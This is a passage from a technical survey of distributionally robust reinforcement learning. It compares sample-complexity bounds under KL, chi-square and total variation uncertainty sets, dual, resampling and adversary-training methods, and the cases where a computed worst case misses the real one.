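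The 2026 theorems of Wang and colleagues are the first upper bounds for KL that reduce to the ordinary rate at small radii. For δ up to 1, the ordinary number of samples is multiplied by

min{ exp(2δ/p_min), 1 + 2√δ/p_min, 2/p_min } + √δ/(1 − γ)

and for δ between 1 and log(1/p_min) by 1/p_min + e^δ/(1 − γ). Their lower bounds, for δ from 1 − γ up to log(1/p_min), multiply the ordinary number by δe^δ/(1 − γ) or by δ²(1 − γ)/p_min, whichever is larger. These are the multiples for γ = 0.99 and p_min = 0.01:

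| KL radius δ | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough samples, as a multiple of the ordinary rate | 2 | 17 | 96 | 300 |
| Fewest possible samples, likewise | 1 | 1 | 11 | 272 |

When the radius δ is below both (1 − γ)² and p_min, the adversary hardly changes the probabilities, so the robust problem needs about as many samples as the ordinary one. For the machine, this limit is 0.01, and at that radius the adversary raises the failure probability only from 0.1 to 0.145.

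At the other extreme, once δ reaches log(1/p_min), only the worst reachable path matters. The analyst then needs to see every possible next state only once, which takes about SA/p_min samples in total, whatever ε is. Wang and colleagues take this rate from earlier work on worst-path problems. To use it, the analyst must know that δ is above the threshold. For example, at a radius of exactly log 10, the adversary can make the machine fail for certain, but if only 8% of the sampled outcomes are failures, the plug-in adversary can raise the failure probability only to 0.97.

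### The main bounds side by side

Except in the last row, the table gives bounds as multiples of the ordinary rate SA/((1 − γ)³ε²). It omits constants and logarithms throughout. All the bounds are for sa-rectangular sets.

| Divergence | Radius δ | Enough samples | Fewest possible samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation, all states reachable | 0 to nearly 1 | (1 − γ)/max{1 − γ, δ} | the same |
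| Chi-square | below (1 − γ)/4 | 1/(1 − γ) | 1 |
| Chi-square | around 1 | 1/(1 − γ) | 1/(1 − γ) |
| Chi-square | above 1/(1 − γ) | δ/(1 − γ) | δ(1 − γ)³ |
| KL | up to the smaller of (1 − γ)² and p_min | 1 | 1 |
| KL | from there to 1 − γ | min{exp(2δ/p_min), 1 + 2√δ/p_min, 2/p_min} + √δ/(1 − γ) | 1 |
| KL | 1 − γ to 1 | the same formula | max{1, δe^δ/(1 − γ), δ²(1 − γ)/p_min} |
| KL | 1 to log(1/p_min) | 1/p_min + e^δ/(1 − γ) | the same formula as in the row above |
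| KL | log(1/p_min) or more | SA/p_min in total | SA/p_min in total |

Only total variation is settled over essentially the whole range. For chi-square, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of 1/(1 − γ) at small radii and (1 − γ)^(−4) at very large ones. For KL, the gap is at most about 1/√(1 − γ) when p_min is at least 1 − γ, which is a factor of 10 at γ = 0.99, but it can be much larger when p_min is tiny. With γ = 0.99, p_min = 0.00001 and δ = 0.0004, the upper bound is about 4,000 times the ordinary rate, the best lower bound is the ordinary rate itself, and nobody knows which is closer to the number of samples needed.

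For s-rectangular sets, Li and colleagues prove that SA/(p_min(1 − γ)⁴ε²) samples suffice at any radius, for KL and for a family of divergences that includes chi-square. The earlier bound of Yang and colleagues grew with S²A². In an inventory problem with γ = 0.9, the measured error fell as 1/√N in the number of samples N, for both KL and chi-square. For long-run average reward, *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and Si, 2025) gives a rate of SA·t²/ε², compared with SA·t/ε² for the non-robust problem. Here t is the mixing time, roughly the number of steps until the starting state no longer matters. The result requires a small radius, because at a large radius the set can contain dynamics under which the starting state always matters. The paper's summary of rates omits p_min even for older KL bounds that contain it, so the comparison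 covers only the other quantities.

### Logged data

Often there is no simulator, only a log of transitions collected under another policy. Each logged transition is still a draw from P0 for its state-action pair, provided the recorded state includes everything that influenced both the choice of action and the outcome. If doctors gave a drug mainly to sicker patients and the log doesn't record how sick they were, the observed transition frequencies will be biased estimates of P0.

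With that assumption, the plug-in method works as before, but the number of samples N(s,a) now varies between state-action pairs. The log must contain enough samples of the pairs that the evaluated policy visits, including those in states that the logging policy rarely reached, because the worst-case dynamics may lead to these states more often. A machine that starts out running spends 47% of its discounted time broken under the nominal dynamics, but 70% under the worst kernel with a KL radius of 0.1.

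Shi and Chi use a coverage coefficient C to measure how well the log covers the best robust policy. For each state-action pair and each kernel in the uncertainty set, they take the share of discounted time that the policy spends at the pair, cap it at 1/S, and divide by the pair's share of the log. C is the largest of these ratios. If the log covers all pairs equally, C is at most A. C is infinite if the log lacks a pair that the policy visits under some kernel in the set, but the log can omit pairs that the policy never visits under any of them.

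Their algorithm subtracts a penalty from each robust update, so that it avoids actions that look good only because the log contains few examples of them. Leaving out a logarithm and some smaller terms, the penalty is

c/(δ(1 − γ)) × 1/√( p̂_min(s,a) N(s,a) )

where p̂_min(s,a) is the smallest positive frequency among the pair's observed next states and c is a constant. The penalty has a cap of about 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible value, and a pair with no data gets the full cap. The algorithm never lets a value fall below zero. With the penalty included, the update is still a contraction, so repeated updates converge as usual.

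The number of logged transitions needed is about

SC/(p*_min(1 − γ)⁴δ²ε²)

where p*_min counts only the transitions that can follow the best policy's actions. The theorem also requires a minimum log size that does not depend on ε. The log must be long enough to show even the rarest transition of the least-visited logged pair, because a penalty based on observed frequencies cannot account for a next state that never occurred. Shi and Chi also prove a lower bound that, for radii slightly below log(1/p*_min), is smaller by a factor of (1 − γ)².

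They tested the penalty on a gambler who bets on coin flips until he has 50 units, has nothing left or has made 100 bets. With a KL radius of 0.1 and 100 samples for each state-action pair and time step, the penalised algorithm found policies with higher robust values than the unpenalised one from every starting balance. The advantage shrank as the number of samples grew. The penalty formula is severe. With γ = 0.9, δ = 0.1, p̂_min = 0.1 and c = 1, a state-action pair needs more than 1,000 transitions before its penalty drops below the cap of 10, even if the logarithm is left out.

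### From an estimate to a guaranteed lower bound

We can turn a plug-in estimate into a high-probability guarantee by subtracting a margin that the sampling error rarely exceeds. Most published theorems are too loose to provide a useful margin. Li and colleagues are unusual in giving explicit constants. Their KL bound applies to a deterministic policy if we delete all other actions from the model, since that policy is then the only one left and therefore optimal. For the machine with 10,000 samples per state, the bound guarantees with 95% probability that the error is below 68, although no policy there can be worth more than 10 and the typical error is about 0.04. The bound also requires p_min, which the analyst usually doesn't know.

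Limits computed from the observed data are much tighter. Suppose the owner observes 10 breakdowns in 100 running steps. The exact binomial calculation gives 0.164 as a 95% upper confidence limit for the failure probability. The robust value falls as that probability rises, so computing it at 0.164 instead of 0.1 gives a lower bound on the true robust value that holds with 95% probability.

| Running steps observed (10% end in breakdown) | Upper limit for the nominal failure probability | Lower bound on the robust value (KL radius 0.1) |
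|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.164 | 2.42 |
| 1,000 | 0.117 | 2.82 |
| 10,000 | 0.105 | 2.96 |

The plug-in estimate is 3.02 in all three cases. The method also works for a sample with no breakdowns. After 100 steps without a breakdown, the plug-in estimate is 10, but the upper limit for the failure probability is 0.03 and the lower bound is 4.58. The owner can compute this bound because she knows that the machine can break and what a broken machine is worth.

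With more than two next states, the dual formula does the same job. Any λ gives a valid lower bound on the worst mean, and for a fixed λ the only unknown in the KL formula is an ordinary average. Two separate batches of samples are enough:

1. From the first batch, choose a candidate value W(s) for every state, somewhat below the plug-in estimate, and a λ for every state-action pair.
2. From the second batch, compute an upper confidence limit U for E0[exp(−W/λ)] at every pair. The worst mean of W is then at least −λ log U − λδ.
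3. Put these lower limits into the robust Bellman update. If the result is at least W(s) in every state, W is a lower bound on the policy's robust value.

The last step works because the true robust update of W is then also at least W. Repeating the update never lowers the result, which converges to the robust value.

For the machine, take W = 2.6 while it runs and 0 once it has broken, with λ = 2.29 for the running state. Suppose the second batch has 100 breakdowns in 1,000 steps. The average of exp(−W/λ) is 0.389. Hoeffding's inequality, which needs only the range of a variable, adds a 95% margin of 0.026. The worst mean is then at least 1.78, and the update gives 1 + 0.9 × 1.78 = 2.60, so the candidate just passes in the running state. It passes automatically in the broken state, because no state is worth less than 0. The result, 2.6, is lower than the 2.82 from the binomial calculation,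 but this method works for any number of next states.

This procedure doesn't use p_min. Hoeffding's margin allows for outcomes that the second batch missed, so rare outcomes loosen the bound but don't invalidate it. The limits for all state-action pairs must hold at once, so with more pairs, each limit needs a smaller chance of failure. For 1,000 pairs and an overall confidence of 95%, each limit may fail with probability 0.00005, which makes the margins about 1.8 times as wide as for a single pair.

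## Does the method work in large problems, and how does it compare with training an adversary?

The methods so far store something for every state-action pair, such as a batch of next states, a running average or a dual variable. This is impossible when states are continuous. In CartPole, a standard test problem, a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright, and the state consists of four real numbers: the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Cutting each into 100 intervals gives 100 million states. With two actions and 100 samples per pair, the plug-in method would need 20 billion transitions.

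Without such a grid, a log almost never contains the same state twice, so each state-action pair in it has a single sample. The plug-in worst mean of one sample is the value of that sample, so the method would learn the nominal value. An estimate of the worst mean therefore has to combine data from similar pairs. Ordinary reinforcement learning does this with function approximation, in which a neural network or another parametric function maps a state and an action to Q(s,a). The robust version must also approximate the dual variables.

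### Learning the dual variable as a function

In 2022, Panaganti, Xu and colleagues, in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data*, replaced the separate searches with one regression. They used total variation balls and assumed a fail state worth 0 that the adversary can always reach, which sets V_min to 0. The total variation formula then becomes

worst mean = sup over c of { (1 − δ)c − E0[ max(c − V, 0) ] }

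Their algorithm, robust fitted Q-iteration, makes c a function of the state and action. It starts from Q = 0 and repeats three steps on a fixed log of nominal transitions:

1. Compute V(s′) for every logged next state as the highest current Q at s′ (or, to evaluate a fixed policy, the policy's average Q there).
2. Fit c(s,a) by minimising the average of max(c(s,a) − V(s′), 0) − (1 − δ)c(s,a) over the log.
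3. Fit the new Q by least squares to the targets r + γ[ (1 − δ)c(s,a) − max(c(s,a) − V(s′), 0) ].

One regression can replace the separate searches because a sufficiently flexible function can take the best value of c at every state-action pair, and this choice also minimises the average loss. The loss in step 2 is the quantile regression loss, so the fitted c(s,a) estimates the 1 − δ quantile of the next state's value. The adversary removes probability from the best outcomes down to this threshold.

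The estimate can be too high or too low, depending on how flexible c is. Suppose two pairs are equally common in the log. Each leads to a next state worth 0 with probability 0.1, and otherwise worth 10 for the first pair and 4 for the second. At δ = 0.1, the worst-case means are 8.0 and 3.2. If c must be the same for both pairs, the regression gives c = 10, which yields the correct 8.0 for the first pair but 2.6 for the second. The second estimate is too low because any value of the dual variable c gives a lower bound on the worst-case mean.

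A function that is too flexible has the opposite effect. If c can fit each logged transition separately, the regression sets c equal to V(s′), and the estimate is 1 − δ times the nominal mean. For example, suppose δ = 0.1 and the next state is worth 5 with probability 0.9 and 20 with probability 0.1. The worst-case mean is 4.5, because the adversary moves the 0.1 probability from the state worth 20 to the fail state. The overfitted estimate is 0.9 × 6.5 = 5.85.

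Panaganti and colleagues prove that the returned policy is within ε of the best robust value if the log has about

C log(|F||G|) / (δ²(1 − γ)⁶ε²)

transitions, where |F| and |G| are the numbers of candidate functions for Q and c. An additional error remains if no candidate fits well. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between the share of discounted time that any policy would spend at a pair under the nominal dynamics and that pair's share of the log. The bound contains no count of states, but like Shi and Chi's KL bound for logged data, it goes to infinity as δ shrinks to zero.

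They tested the algorithm on CartPole and on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. At test time they weakened the force that pushes the cart, replaced some chosen actions with random ones, or stiffened the robot's leg joint. On CartPole the robust algorithm kept higher returns than ordinary fitted Q-iteration and DQN, a standard deep version of Q-learning. It did about as well as soft-robust DQN, though it trained only on nominal data and soft-robust DQN trained on data from several models in the uncertainty set. On Hopper it also did better than the soft-robust method, and its return stayed almost level under small changes in stiffness but declined under larger ones.

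### Extending the regression to other divergences

That work covered only total variation. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, fit both dual variables, λ(s,a) and η(s,a), which extends the regression to KL and chi-square. Their algorithm learns by acting in the nominal environment instead of from a fixed log. It keeps every candidate Q whose robust Bellman error on the data so far is close to the smallest. In each episode it follows the candidate with the highest value at the starting state, so it gathers data where its estimates may still be too high.

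For tasks of H steps and total variation, they prove that about

H⁵ min{H, 1/δ}² d log(|F||G|) / ε²

steps of interaction suffice. Here d is a measure of how many distinct kinds of robust Bellman error the candidate functions can produce, and it can be small even when there are infinitely many states. No coverage coefficient appears, because the algorithm collects its own data.

The KL rate from Ghosh and colleagues has δ² in place of min{H, 1/δ}². It cannot be right at small radii, because it implies that learning needs almost no data as δ goes to zero. It also conflicts with the lower bound they list beside it for problems with finitely many states. With 10 states, 2 actions, δ = 0.1 and p_min = 0.01, the upper rate is 4 and the lower rate is 200,000, in units of H⁵/ε² and ignoring constants and logarithms. The error probably arises because the proof assumes a fixed bound on the dual objective.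 For KL, that objective contains exp(−V/λ) and can become enormous when λ is near zero.

### Do the CartPole results show robustness?

Ghosh and colleagues ran the total variation version on CartPole, where the highest possible return is 500. They trained for 500 episodes on the nominal environment and tested with 20 episodes for each of three random seeds. They compared it with DQN and two versions of GOLF, a non-robust, optimistic value-learning method.

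- When they weakened the pushing force by 40 to 80%, the robust method returned roughly 150 to 400. DQN stayed below about 260, and the GOLF versions mostly returned 60 to 380.
- With poles between a quarter and twice the nominal length, the robust method stayed near 500, and the best baseline returned between 330 and 480.
- With random actions 20 to 50% of the time, the robust method's return was 30 to 60% above DQN's and 15 to 30% above the best baseline's.

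The experiments used only three seeds. The researchers also chose the radius and another setting separately for each type of shift, so some of the advantage may come from tuning.

Another, more basic reason for caution is that the robust update in CartPole can reduce to an ordinary update with a smaller discount factor. In standard CartPole, the state and action fully determine the next state s′. If the adversary can also reach a fail state worth 0, the total variation worst mean at radius δ is (1 − δ)V(s′), so the exact robust update is r + γ(1 − δ)V(s′). With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.6, the radius that Ghosh and colleagues used for random actions, the effective discount factor is 0.396, and a reward ten steps ahead counts for less than a ten-thousandth of an immediate one. A DQN baseline with the same discount factor would show how much of the gain comes from heavier discounting and how much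 from the robust update.

A second comparison in the paper supports the same conclusion. Ghosh and colleagues also ran a tabular method that solves the total variation robust Bellman equation for a given radius. When actions were random 30 to 70% of the time and δ = 0.6, the neural network method's return was two to five times the tabular method's. The tabular method needs a grid over CartPole's continuous states, and a coarse grid is a more likely cause of the gap than a more accurate solution of the same equation, which would not explain so large a difference.

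### Fixing the price of divergence

The penalised form leaves less to learn, because its value under a KL penalty, −λ log E0[exp(−V/λ)], contains no dual variable. One can fit a function u(s,a) to exp(−V(s′)/λ) by ordinary least squares and use r − γλ log u(s,a) as the new Q.

This is simple but sensitive to small numerical errors. With λ = 5, a next state worth 100 has exp(−V/λ) of about 0.000000002. If the fitted u is too high by only 0.00000011, the penalised value falls from 100 to 80, yet an error that small barely changes the least-squares loss. Subtracting a rough forecast of V(s′) before taking the exponential, and adding it back after the logarithm, reduces the problem.

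The penalised form is especially convenient when the dynamics have a linear structure. Suppose every nominal distribution is a mixture of the same d distributions over next states:

P0(s′|s,a) = Σ_i φ_i(s,a) μ_i(s′)

The mixing weights φ_i(s,a) are known features, and the μ_i are unknown. The nominal average of any function of the next state is linear in these features, so a linear regression on d features can estimate it for all pairs (s,a) at once.

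The robust value of a pair is still not linear in the features, because of the logarithm. Ghosh and colleagues mention the general difficulty that robust values may have no simple approximation even when nominal values do. A common way round this is to let the adversary distort each μ_i separately instead of each state-action pair. In a regression of exp(−V(s′)/λ) on the features, the coefficient θ_i estimates the average under μ_i. The worst case for that component is −λ log θ_i, and the robust update is

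Q(s,a) = r(s,a) − γλ Σ_i φ_i(s,a) log θ_i

Each update therefore takes one regression and d logarithms. If the radius were fixed instead of λ, each trial value of λ would require a separate regression. The simplification also changes the uncertainty set, because distorting μ_i affects every state-action pair that uses it.

According to Ghosh and colleagues, earlier work used general function approximation to learn penalised robust policies from logged data and new interaction with the environment. Its guarantees depend on how well the logged data cover the relevant states, and its error bound grows with λ + H.

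### Resampling next states

Another approach changes the simulator instead of the learning algorithm. *Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs* (Wang, Gadot and colleagues, 2024) introduced EWoK, which approximates the KL worst-case kernel. At each step the simulator draws N possible next states from the nominal dynamics, and EWoK picks one to continue from with probability proportional to exp(−v/κ), where v is the current estimate of that state's value. Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then train on the resulting trajectories.

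The temperature κ corresponds to λ in the KL formula for the worst distribution. Wang and colleagues use the same κ everywhere, so the distortion is larger where the next state has more effect on the value, as in the penalised form. If the values converge, the result is the exact worst kernel for a set whose radius varies between state-action pairs. For the machine, κ = 2.66 and a very large N give a failure probability of 0.257 and a value of 3.02, the same results as with a KL radius of 0.1.

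When N is small, the distortion is too mild. The table uses the earlier example, where the next state is worth 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1, and κ = 8.81.

| Next states drawn (N) | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the bad outcome | 0.100 | 0.146 | 0.200 | 0.226 | 0.254 | 0.257 |
| Mean value of the next state | 9.00 | 8.54 | 8.00 | 7.74 | 7.46 | 7.43 |

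EWoK can keep only a state that it has drawn, so resampling from N draws per step can multiply a next state's probability by at most N. An adversary with a KL radius of 0.1 can raise an outcome's probability from 0.001 to 0.037. EWoK needs at least 37 draws per step to do the same.

Wang and colleagues prove that repeated tilting converges to the worst-case kernel. Each round computes the policy's value under the current kernel and uses it to tilt the nominal dynamics again. This multiplies the error bound by γ each time. The proof assumes exact values and the right temperature at every state-action pair, so it does not cover the practical version, which uses a single κ and a neural network.

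#### Tests of EWoK

Wang and colleagues first tested EWoK on Cliff Walking, a small grid where the exact robust solution is available. The agent has to reach a goal quickly without falling off a cliff, and it sometimes slips to a neighbouring square. The best nominal policy walks along the edge. Q-learning with EWoK used only nominal samples and learned to keep away from the edge, much like the exact robust policy.

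They then trained agents on CartPole and on standing, walking and running tasks for a simulated two-legged walker. They added random noise to the CartPole state and to the walker's actions, since N draws from a deterministic simulator would be identical. At test time they changed the noise or a physical parameter, such as the mass of the cart, the length of the pole or the damping of the walker's joints.

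On CartPole, EWoK had higher returns under these changes than the same algorithm without it. It also did better than domain randomisation. This is a fairly strong result for EWoK, because each domain randomisation agent had trained with varying values of the parameter that changed in its test, while a single EWoK agent was tested on all the changes.

On the walker tasks, EWoK generally lost less return than the ordinary algorithms SAC and TD3 when the dynamics shifted, but in running it had a lower return under the nominal dynamics. A smaller κ helped under shifts, but Wang and colleagues warn that too small a value makes the policy too cautious. A very small N gave little benefit, which fits the calculation above, and larger values did not always help further.

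EWoK requires a simulator that can produce several next states from the same state, so it does not work with logged data alone. It can also evaluate a fixed policy. To do this, one trains only the value estimate on the resampled trajectories, then measures the policy's average return under resampling. This average estimates the policy's value under dynamics that one can simulate.

### Planning from the current state

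A robot or a game program often needs a good action only for its current state. Monte Carlo tree search, the planning method used in the Go program AlphaGo, simulates many trajectories from that state and stores the results in a tree. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (Dam, Panaganti and colleagues, 2025) makes this search robust. At each state-action pair in the tree, the algorithm counts the next states seen so far and computes the worst-case mean value over distributions close to the observed frequencies. It therefore solves the inner problem only at pairs the search visits, and needs no function approximation for the dual variables.

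They prove that the error in the estimated value of the starting state falls as n^(−1/2), where n is the number of simulated trajectories. Ordinary tree search has the same rate. The proof does not show how the error depends on the numbers of states and actions or on the depth of the tree, and in a large problem that dependence could matter more than the rate.

The experiments were small. In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a grid with holes and sometimes slips. The table gives the percentage of runs that reached the goal when the planner assumed a slip probability of 0.3. All robust versions used a radius of 0.5, and the results cover 100 random seeds. The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move between states and is not an f-divergence.

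| Actual slip probability | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tree search | 15 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| Total variation | 18 | 15 | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| Chi-square | 55 | 45 | 35 | 25 | 18 |
| Wasserstein | 58 | 48 | 32 | 28 | 20 |

The chi-square version reached the goal more than three times as often as ordinary search even when the assumed slip probability was correct. When the model is correct, no robust policy can have a higher expected return than the best ordinary policy, so the ordinary search must have ended far from the best policy, unless discounting made expected return differ greatly from the chance of success. The table therefore does not show how much of the gain comes from protection against a wrong model and how much from a search that happened to work better.

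Dam and colleagues found a clearer effect in a problem about when to exercise a financial option. The ordinary planner used a model in which the price rose with probability 0.5 at each step. Its average reward was about 5 when that model was correct but nearly 0 when the actual probability was 0.8. The robust planners' rewards varied less across the range of probabilities.

### Returns under chosen shifts are not worst-case values

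Almost all these experiments train a policy and measure its return after a change the researchers chose. The results are useful evidence that the policies tolerate such changes, but they provide little evidence that the estimated robust value is accurate, because a longer pole or a weaker push need not be the worst dynamics in the set, or belong to the set at all. Wang and colleagues point out that their test shifts do not follow the KL assumptions behind EWoK. Of the experiments above, only Cliff Walking has an exact robust solution for comparison.

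The guaranteed lower bound from the previous section does not extend to large problems either. It requires a candidate value function W whose robust update is at least W in every state. With continuous states, we can check this inequality only at sampled states, and it may fail at others.

A more direct test would be to simulate a policy under the worst kernel implied by the method. For KL, this means resampling next states using the learned values and λ. If the estimated robust value is 300 but the policy returns 450 under that kernel, then the values, the dual variables or the resampling must be wrong.

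### Training an adversary instead

An adversary can learn to lower the policy's return without a formula for the worst case, given some way to disturb the environment and enough training.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to scheduling a prostate cancer drug. Continuous treatment kills the drug-sensitive cells and leaves resistant ones to grow without competition, so pausing treatment at the right times can delay progression. Each month, the policy decides whether to treat based only on its past decisions and the history of a blood marker. The simulator follows each patient for up to 65 months, and the policy's score is the average number of months before the disease progresses.

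Xie and colleagues drew 32 settings of two uncertain parameters, one for competition between the cell types and one for their growth. The adversary chooses the setting in a share ρ of the months, and the setting is random in the rest. They trained robust policies against such an adversary. To evaluate each policy, they held it fixed and trained an adversary against it with PPO, a standard algorithm for training policies.

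| Condition | Policy trained without an adversary | Robust policies |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal simulator | 50.35 | 48.13 to 48.77 |
| Random settings, no adversary | 45.74 | 53.07 to 53.45 |
| Adversary in a quarter of the months | 39.12 | 46.57 |
| Adversary in every month | 17.46 | 25.08 |

In the last two rows, the robust figures are for the policies trained with ρ = 0.25 and ρ = 0.5, respectively. The robust policies lost about two months in the nominal simulator but gained seven to eight months against an adversary. They also did better on 32 settings not used in training.

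The adversarial figures, 25.08 and 17.46 months, are upper estimates of the true worst case, because a better adversary might push either policy lower. The gap of nearly eight months is therefore reliable only if the two adversaries came about equally close to the worst case for their respective policies.

#### How much does the choice of adversary matter?

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, studied adversaries that cannot change the environment but can shift each number in an agent's observation by a small amount. They found that the training settings that produce the strongest attacker against one agent often produce a weak attacker against another. An agent can therefore look robust in an evaluation with a few attackers only because nobody found the right settings for attacking it.

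They responded by training many more attackers, 2,328 for each agent, while earlier studies typically used between 30 and 200. Every attacker's expected return is an upper bound on the worst case, so the lowest return that any attacker achieves is the most informative.

With so many attackers, the lowest average return is also likely to be too low by chance. If all 2,328 were equally strong and each average had a standard error of 10, the lowest would be about 35 below the true expected return. Rerunning the attacker with the lowest average on new episodes removes this effect.

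### Which way each method errs

| Source of error | Dual method | Trained adversary |
|---|---|---|
| The search stops early or uses too simple a function | worst-case value too low | too high |
| The search fits too few samples too closely | too high | little effect if the test uses new episodes |
| The value function is inaccurate | either direction | no effect on the measured return |
| The analyst reports the lowest of many noisy results | does not arise | too low |

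The first row is the main argument for the dual method, because an imperfect dual variable leads to underestimating a policy, which is the safer mistake. This advantage is clear only in small problems, where the analyst can control the errors in the second and third rows. In large problems, an inaccurate value function can raise the estimate by more than an imperfect dual variable lowers it.

Training an adversary has the advantage that its result does not depend on a learned value function. If a policy's average return drops to 100 under a disturbance that the uncertainty set allows, the worst case is at most 100, apart from sampling noise in the average. Someone can also replay the disturbance to see what went wrong. The two methods work well together because the return under the adversary can be compared with the dual estimate of the worst-case value. Both are more credible if the two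 numbers are close, while a large gap means that either the adversary is weak or the dual estimate is inaccurate.

The dual method usually needs less computation than training an adversary. It fits one extra function to the same nominal data, or none in the penalised KL form. Andam and colleagues estimate that training a second agent roughly doubles the computation, and an evaluation with many attackers needs far more.

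### What an adversary can disturb that the dual cannot

The dual formulas reweight next states that the nominal dynamics can produce. Many real problems take another form.

A faulty sensor leaves the state unchanged but gives the policy a wrong observation of it. In the treatment study, random errors of up to about 20% in the blood marker cut the result of the policy trained without an adversary from 50.35 months to 32.96. A policy trained with such errors reached 44.49 months. Reweighting the next states of the disease would not reveal this weakness, because the policy would still receive a correct observation of each one.

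Observation errors can also be studied without training an adversary. Andam and colleagues compute limits on how much a small change in the observation can change the policy's action probabilities. They then reweight recorded trajectories as if the policy chose good actions as rarely, and bad actions as often, as those limits allow. This resembles reweighting whole trajectories under a KL budget. In both methods, most weights shrink towards zero and a few become very large over long trajectories, so Andam and colleagues work with shorter stretches.

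**Physical parameters.** In the treatment simulator, the numbers of sensitive and resistant cells and the decision to treat determine next month's cell numbers. Because only one outcome is possible, a KL or chi-square ball around the nominal distribution contains no other distribution, whatever its radius. The same is true of a total variation ball, unless it also admits next states outside the nominal support, such as the fail state in the CartPole example. With a ball confined to the nominal support, the dual method would therefore return the nominal 50.35 months as the worst case, while the adversary in the same simulator found 17.46 months.

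The dual can handle such parameters if the analyst makes them random. If a parameter is redrawn every month, the draw is part of the nominal randomness, and the adversary in the dual can reweight it. If it stays fixed for a whole run, the analyst can draw many parameter values, estimate the policy's average return for each, and apply the KL formula once to those averages. Both approaches cover only the parameter values that the analyst included.

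An opponent or another driver reacts to what the policy does and may remember it. Nominal data contain only the moves such agents made during data collection, and a ball around the observed frequencies of those moves excludes all others. A trained adversary can take the other agent's place and try any move the rules allow.

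## When does the computed worst case miss the real one?

The dual formulas give the worst case over the uncertainty set. If the set leaves out dynamics that can occur, the robust value may be too high, and more data or computation will not correct it. The value may be too low if the set includes dynamics that could never occur. The examples below use exact probabilities, so none of their errors come from sampling.

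### Outcomes that the nominal dynamics never produce

In the earlier example, the next state is worth 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1, and the radius is 0.1. If we add a third state, worth −100, that the nominal dynamics never reach, the KL worst mean stays at 7.43 and the chi-square worst mean at 8.05, because both adversaries can only reweight next states in the nominal support.

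If a total variation ball allows transitions to every state, the adversary moves probability 0.1 from the state worth 10 to the state worth −100. The worst-case mean then falls from 8 to 9 − 0.1 × 110 = −2.

If the real dynamics reach the new state with just 1.5% probability, the real mean is 7.37, which is below the KL worst mean. A larger KL or chi-square radius does not solve the problem, because at any radius these worst means stay at or above 0, the lowest value the nominal dynamics can produce.

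One remedy is to add the missing outcome to the nominal model with a small probability, so the adversary can reweight it. The table shows the worst-case means at δ = 0.1 for several values of that probability.

| Probability given to the −100 state | KL | Chi-square | Total variation, all states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.43 | 8.05 | −2.00 |
| 0.000001 | 7.23 | 8.05 | −2.00 |
| 0.001 | 4.76 | 7.45 | −2.11 |
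| 0.01 | 0.14 | 4.35 | −3.09 |

Under KL and chi-square, the result now depends heavily on a probability the analyst had to guess. The total variation result hardly depends on it, but a ball that admits every state may be far too pessimistic, since it lets a cart jump to any position on its track. Wang and colleagues, who developed EWoK, similarly consider the R-contamination model too conservative in practice because its adversary can take the agent to any state.

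### The fail-state assumption

Admitting every state creates an estimation problem, because the total variation formula needs V_min, the lowest value of any state. An analyst who sees only trajectories from the nominal dynamics cannot tell whether the unreached state is worth −100, as it is here, or 0. The worst mean is −2 in the first case and 8 in the second, so any estimate must be wrong by at least 5 in one of them, however many trajectories the analyst collects.

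The worst-case dynamics may lead to states that the agent never visited in training, a problem that Ghosh, Atia and Wang call the information deficit in *ORVIT*. An analyst with a generative model can avoid it if she knows that such a state exists, since she can start the simulator there and estimate the state's value.

Other papers avoid this problem by assumption. Some assume a fail state with value 0, as Panaganti and colleagues did for robust fitted Q-iteration. Others assume that the lowest robust value of any state is 0, without specifying which state has it. Either assumption makes V_min known, so the rest can be estimated from nominal samples. According to Ghosh and colleagues, fail-state assumptions make the worst-case shift predictable but are hard to justify when the real dynamics are unknown.

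A lower bound needs only a weaker assumption. The total variation formula never rises when V_min falls, so any number known to be at or below every state's value gives a valid bound. If no reward is below r_min, r_min/(1 − γ) is such a number. When rewards are non-negative, r_min can be 0, so setting V_min to 0 is safe even without a fail state. If rewards can be negative, setting V_min to 0 may make the robust value too high, as it does in the example. However, r_min/(1 − γ) can be far below every state's value. With γ = 0.99 and a possible penalty of 1 per step, it is −100, even if the penalty is rare and no state's value is below −5.

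Ghosh and colleagues prefer KL and chi-square balls partly because they avoid the information deficit. These balls avoid it by excluding the unvisited states. This makes the robust value easier to learn, but the real dynamics may still reach those states.

### Simulators without randomness

Many physics simulators are deterministic. As in the prostate cancer example, a KL or chi-square ball then contains only the nominal dynamics, so the robust value equals the nominal value at any radius, even if the simulator has the wrong friction or mass.

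Experimenters therefore add noise, but the computed worst case then depends on the noise they choose. Suppose they add normal noise with standard deviation σ to one state variable, and the value changes by g per unit of that variable. By the KL formula for normal distributions, the adversary's worst choice is to shift the variable's mean by σ√(2δ) in the harmful direction and leave its spread unchanged, which lowers the expected value by gσ√(2δ). At δ = 0.1, the shift is 0.0045 for σ = 0.01 and 0.045 for σ = 0.1.

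If a variable has normal noise with standard deviation σ, a modelling error that shifts it by Δ at every step has a KL divergence of Δ²/(2σ²) from the nominal dynamics. For Δ = 0.05, this is 12.5 when σ = 0.01 and 0.125 when σ = 0.1. A radius of δ = 12.5 is impractical to estimate from samples, because the effective sample size is only about exp(−2δ) of the actual one, or one in 70 billion. The noise therefore cannot be much smaller than the errors the analyst wants to guard against. But large noise also changes the nominal problem, and a policy that works well in the noisy simulator may be needlessly cautious on a machine without that noise.

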